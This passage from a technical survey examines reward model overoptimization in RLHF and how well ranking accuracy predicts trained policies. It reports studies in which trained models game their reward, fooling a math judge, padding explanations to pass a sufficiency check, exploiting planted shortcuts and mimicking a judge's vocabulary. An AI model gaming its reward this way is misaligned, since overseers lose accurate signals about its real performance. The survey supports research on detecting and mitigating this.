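3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from the comparisons. These are the proxies.
4. Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning optimizes a proxy, and the gold model scores the results.

This design uses the gold model to measure the harm from the proxy's mistakes, so it can't measure the harm from the gold model's own mistakes as a proxy for people. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it selected a description of a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000 an answer about potholes (0.55). The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above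 the correct one, the sponge.

Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models' scores correlate with each other, so the results may not carry over to real human preferences.

### The two overoptimization curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, and let the initial policy's gold score be 0. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

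- Best-of-n: d · (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. A larger α means a steeper early rise, and a larger β means that further optimization erodes the gain sooner. (The second formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak score. The score returns to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

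Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

They interpret α as reflecting random noise in the proxy, and β as mostly reflecting responses unlike those the proxy learned from. Independent, normally distributed noise would only slow the rise in the gold score, so it can't explain a fall. The previous section gives one alternative explanation, based on tails.

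Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same data made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but despite the difference in size, their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

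At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less and overoptimized less than best-of-n. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without changing either score. The two methods' gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked higher. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

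A KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Hand-written true rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote the true rewards and nine proxies for four simulated tasks (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They mainly varied the size of the policy network. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as policies became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell abruptly because the policy switched to a different kind of behavior. For example, the on-ramp blocking described earlier appeared only with larger networks.

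The kind of mistake in the proxy seems to matter, though nine cases are too few to be sure. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy included the right terms but weighted them wrongly, and in three of the four where it measured a different quantity from the intended one. It also fell in the ninth case, where the proxy covered only part of the road.

The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the settings where reward hacking occurred. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies from early in training, but it was still high, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have had little warning.

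The insulin task shows that experimenters choose which reward counts as "true." Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Laidlaw and colleagues later used a diabetes simulator in which the proxy prioritizes cost. A policy that gives more insulin to lower the health risk could count as hacking in the first study and as an improvement in the second.

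### Ensembles of proxies

In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then optimized one of three combinations: the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

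Best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws showed no overoptimization when responses were ranked by their lowest proxy score or with a penalty for variance across the proxies. Averaging the proxy scores still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Compared with using a single proxy, final gold scores were up to about 30% higher without label noise and up to about 75% higher with it.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious combinations reduced it, but prevented it only when used with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

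Both cautious methods use the sizes of the scores, and the right weight on the variance depends on the scores' units. All five proxies learned from the same comparisons, so they may share errors that combining them can't remove.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's responses and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to forecast the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay constant, the final gold score is higher than after a single round by

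β · d · log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount, so the gain from each further round shrinks.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

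Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, and restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Gao and colleagues instead assumed in their forecast that each round continues from the previous round's final policy. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, policies that had overoptimized in an early round often failed to recover, even with a better proxy. The shrinking gains match the forecast, but the assumption that distances add up across rounds looks unsafe unless each round stops early.

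### Tasks with known answers

Recent experiments on mathematics and law measure the true reward by counting correct answers, so they don't need a gold model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. The judge could see the correct answer, but the trained model still learned to fool it, and the true reward collapsed.

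As a remedy, Ackermann and colleagues penalize large gradients, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a sharp peak must be an error. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and worked better than a KL penalty. They concede that the gradient penalty may not help where the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region.

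Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a planted shortcut to the reward. They measured the true reward on problems without the shortcut. Under plain reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps.

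| Training method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (1) | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions (5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions (10) | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The method in the last three rows starts with brief supervised training on clean data. It finds the 1, 5 or 10 main directions in which this training changes each weight matrix's output, then restricts reinforcement learning to those directions. Learning the shortcut apparently requires other directions, at least at first.

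The result is promising but preliminary, since it covers only one small model and one loophole, and the method needs clean examples. The versions with 5 and 10 directions showed no hacking until about step 200. If the stated batch size counts responses, two passes take about 190 steps, so the table may end just before those versions start to fail.

The true score can also fall when the policy has hardly moved. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions raised its proxy reward from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007, compared with 0.19 for best-of-n with two draws. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, while the responses had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

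### Stronger judges and human ratings

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so developers often have a language model grade answers against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. At each checkpoint, they identified the criteria that the model newly passed according to GPT-4o-mini. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training.

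The panel's overall score mostly levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the score was still improving at the end of training.

The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with each other, but Mahmoud and colleagues do not treat it as ground truth. The panel also used the same rubrics as the training grader, so it couldn't detect anything the rubrics left out. Even after training with the stronger grader, judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

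Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings directly. They predict how much a small amount of optimization will improve human ratings before anyone carries it out. Their formula follows from the earlier result that the true value changes at the rate Cov(T, P) as s = 1/λ grows, where T is the true reward and P the proxy. A small s therefore gains about s · Cov(T, P), at a KL divergence of about s² · Var(P)/2. Eliminating s gives

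true gain ≈ √2 · Cov(T, P)/σ · √KL,

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. A further term, proportional to the KL divergence itself, corrects for curvature. The result has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, αd − βd², although it describes a different method and only small changes.

The researchers estimated both terms from 30% of the rated items and predicted the gains on the rest. Including the curvature term made the predictions more accurate on ratings of summaries, translations and stories. But they tested only KL divergences up to 0.1, which even best-of-two exceeds, so the study provides little evidence about later declines. When they trained a model, the gain was about half the prediction, with a reward model used in place of the human raters.

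### What a fall or a gap can show

Wahi treats a step that raises the proxy value and lowers the true value as a working sign of overoptimization. The two rewards don't need to share a common scale, because each is compared only with its own earlier value.

The size of the gap between the proxy and the true reward is meaningful only if both use the same scale. If the proxy is the true reward plus 5, the gap is always 5 and optimization does no harm. Subtracting the initial gap removes the constant but doesn't correct for different units. If the proxy is twice the true reward and training raises the true reward from 0.5 to 0.8, the gap grows by 0.3 although nothing has gone wrong.

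Gao and colleagues therefore put their scores on a common scale after the experiments, and the gaps they report between proxy and gold scores are meaningful only on that scale. They shifted each model's scores to average zero on the initial policy's responses, scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, and rescaled the proxy scores to predict the gold model's preferences as well as possible.

Wolf and colleagues also standardize the proxy and gold scores, then compare their distributions. This comparison can miss the most important errors. If three responses have gold scores of −1, 0 and 1 and proxy scores of 1, 0 and −1, the two distributions are identical, but the proxy ranks the responses in reverse order.

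Even the direction of change in the mean gold score can depend on how the scores are spaced, since changing the spacing while keeping their order could turn a fall into a rise. Accuracy avoids this problem because each answer is either correct or incorrect. In this respect, the falls in accuracy on the mathematics and legal tasks are stronger evidence than a fall in a mean gold score.

Hacking can also occur without a fall in the true score. Wahi reports that a revised prompt that copied a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. In the robot experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), the overall success rate rose, but one kind of failure became more common. Whether the true score fell depends on how much weight the true reward gives to that failure.

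### Wrong order or wrong spacing

Best-of-n uses only the order in which the proxy ranks responses and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores, so a fall in the gold score under best-of-n must come from the proxy ranking responses in the wrong order. Reinforcement learning uses both the order and the gaps, so a fall there could come from errors in either.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gaps between a proxy's scores had little relation to the gaps between the gold model's scores, because the labels recorded only which response had the higher gold score, not by how much. The similar curves for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning suggest that ranking responses in the wrong order caused much of the decline in reinforcement learning too, but they don't prove it.

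Testing spacing alone requires keeping the order correct and changing only the gaps between rewards. Razin and colleagues did this by compressing the true reward, which slowed training. They tested only this one kind of distortion, and didn't test whether wrong spacing can make a model do worse on important prompts in order to do better on unimportant ones.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly comparing the effects of wrong order and wrong levels. In its task, a model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and cites the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each one. The researchers damaged the exact reward based on these results in different ways, measured how often each damaged version misordered pairs of explanations,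 and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two training runs.

| Reward used for training | Misordered pairs (ties count half) | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Similar features merged | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 13.2% | 0.692 |
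| Random errors in 15% of features | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |

An explanation that cites nearly every feature always passes the sufficiency check, so the model padded its explanations. In the first run, the proxy score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true reward fell to 0.667.

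Another version of the reward lacked one of the access rules. By the end of training, its scores were more than 0.3 below the true reward, but the true reward still rose to 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact reward. In separate tests, rewards with a missing rule misordered only 2% to 4% of pairs. Training compared responses to the same prompt, so an error that lowered all their scores equally would have cancelled out.

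The experiment therefore separates the effect of wrong order from that of wrong overall levels, but not from that of wrong spacing between responses. In the original experiment, the final true reward was 0.218 lower with the sufficiency check than with the exact reward. In ten runs with different software and settings, it was only 0.017 to 0.096 lower.

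## What ranking accuracy predicts about trained policies

Developers usually have to choose a reward model before they can see what training with it does. Most compare candidates by ranking accuracy, because measuring it requires only labelled comparisons, not a numerical true reward. Ranking accuracy is useful for this choice if more accurate reward models also produce better policies, and since 2024 several groups have measured how often they do.

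### The test and its hidden assumption

In the simplest test of ranking accuracy, each item is a prompt with one response that annotators prefer and one that they reject. The reward model passes if it gives the preferred response the higher score, so random scores pass half the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct response and three incorrect ones for most items. The correct response must score highest of the four, which happens 25% of the time with random scores. A separate set of questions has several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns extra credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This is the only part of the benchmark that uses the sizes of the scores.

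A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on which responses are in the test. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs two generally good answers, only one of which meets the user's needs. The reward model with the highest average on RewardBench 2 (84.1%) gets only 67% to 72% of these pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. Another model, internlm2-7b-reward, beats it in two of the three subject areas. Part of the drop occurs because the reward models didn't see the users' profiles.

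*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking accuracy also treats every failed item as equally harmful. Swapping two terrible responses that the policy almost never writes lowers accuracy as much as ranking a terrible response above an excellent one. The earlier top-error and bottom-error proxies showed how misleading this can be under strong optimization.

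### Reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made reward models of varying quality by training ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same comparisons, after flipping a different share of the labels for each copy. They then treated each copy in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

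Regret requires the best policy at a given KL divergence, which nobody can compute for a language model. Wen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the attainable gain each proxy delivered:

(true value after training on the proxy − initial true value) / (true value after training on the true reward − initial true value).

Both training runs use the same settings. If training on the true reward raises the true value from 2 to 6 and training on the proxy raises it from 2 to 5, the share is 0.75. The share is negative if training on the proxy lowers the true value. The table shows how this share correlated with accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

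| Correlation | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson (linear) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (ranks only) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Accuracy therefore helped predict the gain, more so for best-of-n than for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different shares of it. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show how well accuracy predicts the result of training that keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

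For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the gain best when the preferred responses in the test items came from the middle of the true ranking and the rejected ones from lower down. For PPO, the best test items compared top responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy ends up producing responses for which only distinctions near the top matter. Drawing the test responses from the policy had no consistent benefit. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

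The correlation also depended on which prompts were used to measure accuracy. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the gain on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics correlated at only about 0.15 with that gain, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others. As the researchers reworded a larger share of the test prompts, the correlation steadily weakened under PPO but was less affected under best-of-n.

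There is one simple case in which accuracy would settle everything. Suppose that the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Let d be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. A response that scores one point higher on the proxy is then better by d points on average. Wen and colleagues relate d to accuracy numerically, but there is also an exact formula:

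accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d)/π.

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to d = 0.5, and 90% to d = 0.9. Some pairs of proxy and true reward in the experiments were far from this curve. With one reward model as the true reward, strong best-of-n optimization hardly lowered the true value. With another, it lowered the true value for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies that were harmless in the first case. The noise in real reward models is evidently not independent of the true reward.

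### Public benchmarks and trained policies

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correlation with the trained policy's performance among the criteria for a good reward-model benchmark. RewardBench 2 meets this criterion for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' average results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

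RewardBench 2 also reports results for policies trained with PPO on 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark mostly led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 achieved with DPO. The scores distinguished poor reward models from decent ones but didn't predict which decent ones would produce better policies. One reason may be that the paper reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any decline later in training.

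Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They had started from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Using a different base model hurt performance the most. Malik and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks also correlated well with best-of-n results and poorly with RLHF results.

Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and ordinary accuracy counts a right verdict as correct even when the reasoning behind it is bad. *R-Align* (2026) finds that accuracy only weakly predicts the trained policy's performance for such models, while a score that also checks the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance on one benchmark. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on their personalized pairs predicts both best-of-n and PPO results better than accuracy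 on earlier personalization benchmarks does.

### Errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues partly explain the weak link between accuracy and training results by working out which errors affect policy gradient. They consider a single prompt and a policy whose logit for each response is a weighted sum of that response's features. In the simplest case, where no two responses share features, the logit of response y changes at the rate π(y) × (proxy advantage of y), as in the earlier section on optimizers.

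An error in a response's proxy reward is usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's initial average. Exact gradient ascent never lowers the policy's average proxy reward, so the response stays below average throughout training and keeps losing probability. It makes little difference whether its score is slightly or far too low. The exceptions are when the response is the best one available, so the policy should have learned it, and when it shares features with high-scoring responses, which can pull its probability up.

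Errors on improbable responses also do little harm for a while, because a response's effect on the policy is proportional to its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and on the true reward gives nearly the same policy up to time T if the misscored responses are rare enough at the start. The allowed probability shrinks very fast as T grows. With feature vectors of length at most 1 and errors of at most 2, keeping the two policies within 1% of each other (in total variation) until T = 1 requires the misscored responses to have a combined initial probability below about 5 in 10 million. For T = 2, the limit is about 2 in 100 billion. A rare response with the highest proxy score can still become dominant eventually, so the theorem is consistent with the error-regret mismatch described earlier, which concerns fully optimized policies.

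### A low score for a mediocre response

Some proxy errors even speed up training. In one of the paper's examples, the best response has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses, each with a true reward of −1, share the remaining 45%. The table gives the initial rates of change in the logits under the true reward and under a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1.

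| Response | Initial probability | True reward | Change in logit (true reward) | Proxy reward | Change in logit (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast as the best response's because the policy produces the mediocre response ten times as often. The best response's probability therefore falls at first. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost all the time, then learns very slowly because it rarely samples or reinforces anything else. Under the proxy, the best response's probability rises from the start.

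Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best response starts with a small probability p, escaping the mediocre response takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), while training on the proxy brings the policy close to the best response in time of at most order 1/p. The difference between these bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly, increasing by a factor of only 1.7 when p becomes a thousand times smaller.

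The theorem is about the time until the true value exceeds the mediocre response's reward, so the error helps only developers who train for long enough. In the example, training on the true reward initially raises the true value at a rate of 0.23, while training on the proxy initially lowers it at a rate of 0.009, so a developer who stops early would prefer the true reward.

The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even if they don't lead to reward hacking. A bad response can do harm when the proxy scores it above the best response, but also when its score is between the policy's average and the best response's, because the policy may stall on that response. This can happen even if the proxy ranks every response correctly. Suppose the probabilities in the table stay the same, but the middle response has a true reward of −0.9 and a proxy score of 0.8. Ranking accuracy is 100%, but the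 policy follows the same path as before and stalls on the middle response, with a true value near −0.9, slightly below the −0.85 it started with.

This matters when a reward gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both taught it both. In other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, especially when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start of training.

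### Accuracy weighted by harm

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to define a new measure, *harm-aware accuracy*. An item counts as an error only if some rejected response scores at least as high as both the preferred response and the average of the policy's own responses to that prompt. If that average is 0.5 and the preferred response scores 0.1, a rejected response that scores 0.7 makes the item an error, but one that scores 0.3 does not. A second variant gives more weight to items whose responses the policy is likely to produce.

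A reward model gets 100% on this measure if it scores every labelled response below the policy's average, even if the policy should learn some of those responses. To avoid this flaw, developers would need to know which responses are the best available.

To test the measures, the researchers trained four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 public reward models. They trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method, and treated another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the true gain than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually gave a gain closer to the best available than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Weighting by probability did not consistently help.

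The improvement started from a low base, with every correlation below 0.4 and some negative. Results were similar with another set of prompts, another true reward, and a GPT model as the judge. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts, with negative correlations. Wen and colleagues found a much higher correlation for PPO, 0.61, probably because their reward models differed only in how many labels had been flipped, whereas the 13 public models here differ in size, training data and base model.

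### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

When developers write a reward by hand for a robot or a game, they can compare it with an expert's preferences between whole runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, do this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is Kendall's tau-b:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the expert ties. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the ranking accuracy minus 1, so, like ranking accuracy, it gives every reversal the same weight.

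In the paper's driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. The expert also judges a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, whose expected return is 4. She would rather stay parked than take the gamble, but the reward ranks the gamble higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If parking returned 4 instead, it would tie with the gamble under the reward, and the coefficient would be 5/√(6 · 5), or 0.91, because a tie lowers it less than a reversal does.

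The coefficient is 1 on the three definite outcomes alone, and it would still be 1 if the crash returned −1 or −5,000. Only the comparison with the gamble shows that the penalty for crashing is too small and would have to exceed 90.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping never changes the coefficient if the two sides of every comparison have the same distribution of starting states. Multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant also has no effect if runs never end (the example of the detour and the shortcut shows why this condition matters).

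In a user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must eat and drink. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The expert's ranking of 12 runs came from the task's performance measure, so it was less noisy than a human's ranking would be.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used human preferences and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% otherwise. With six people in one group and five in the other, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

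The follow-up also trains reward models to maximize the coefficient directly. Counting pairs gives no gradient, so the method replaces each count with a smooth function of the difference in returns and maximizes the average of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, and y is 1 if the annotator prefers the first and −1 otherwise. As α grows, the average approaches the coefficient. In that limit, with error-free labels, the best rewards are exactly those that order every labelled pair correctly, however large or small the differences. Because tanh levels off, a few badly misranked pairs have little influence, whereas the usual logistic loss keeps pushing hard on them.

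The results were mixed. In the landing task, the new loss led to a 70% success rate, compared with 50% for the usual loss, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the new loss led to a weight of 7.0 on forward progress, compared with 0.5 for the usual loss, and its agents averaged 271 seconds per lap instead of 278.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested whether the coefficient predicts which agents will be preferred after training. A language model wrote candidate rewards for the same game, and a model that can process video compared the trained agents. From a pool of 400 comparisons, they drew samples of different sizes and checked how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the preferred agent. The coefficient predicted the preferred agent comfortably better than chance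 only after about 100 comparisons. Their system had used it to discard half the candidates based on 10 comparisons per round, for at most four rounds, so they concede that this filter probably contributed little.

Sampling error explains some of this. If a reward agrees with 80% of independent comparisons, its coefficient is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.25 after 10 comparisons and 0.08 after 100. Ten comparisons are too few to reliably distinguish it from a reward that agrees 70% of the time, whose coefficient is 0.4.

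### What a rank test licenses

For best-of-two sampling, a rank test comes close to measuring exactly what developers want to know. Suppose that we draw two responses from the policy and keep the one with the higher proxy score. If the proxy orders them correctly, we end up half the true gap above the pair's average, and otherwise half the gap below it. Averaging over pairs gives

share of the attainable gain = 2w − 1,

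where w is ranking accuracy with each pair weighted by its true gap. Suppose that half of the pairs have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 9, and that the proxy orders 80% of all pairs correctly. If all the errors are on small gaps, w is 0.96 and the proxy delivers 92% of the attainable gain. If they are all on large gaps, w is 0.64 and it delivers 28%.

High accuracy justifies choosing a reward model for best-of-n with a small n if it is measured on the policy's own responses to prompts like those it will face. The justification is stronger if annotators also record which differences are large. For a larger n, each test item should compare one response with many others, because a single overrated response matters more as n grows. A test that compares one response with three others gives little evidence about how well the reward model will choose the best of 1,000.

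For policy gradient, the evidence supports using accuracy to reject poor reward models, but not to choose among good ones. Accuracy doesn't measure reward variance, which affects the speed of training, and it doesn't show where a particular policy will stall. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own setup instead of downloading the model. For reward models that give reasons, checking the reasoning as well as the verdict, as *R-Align* does, may narrow the choice further. To choose among the remaining candidates, developers still have to train a policy with each one and have people or another independent judge compare the results.
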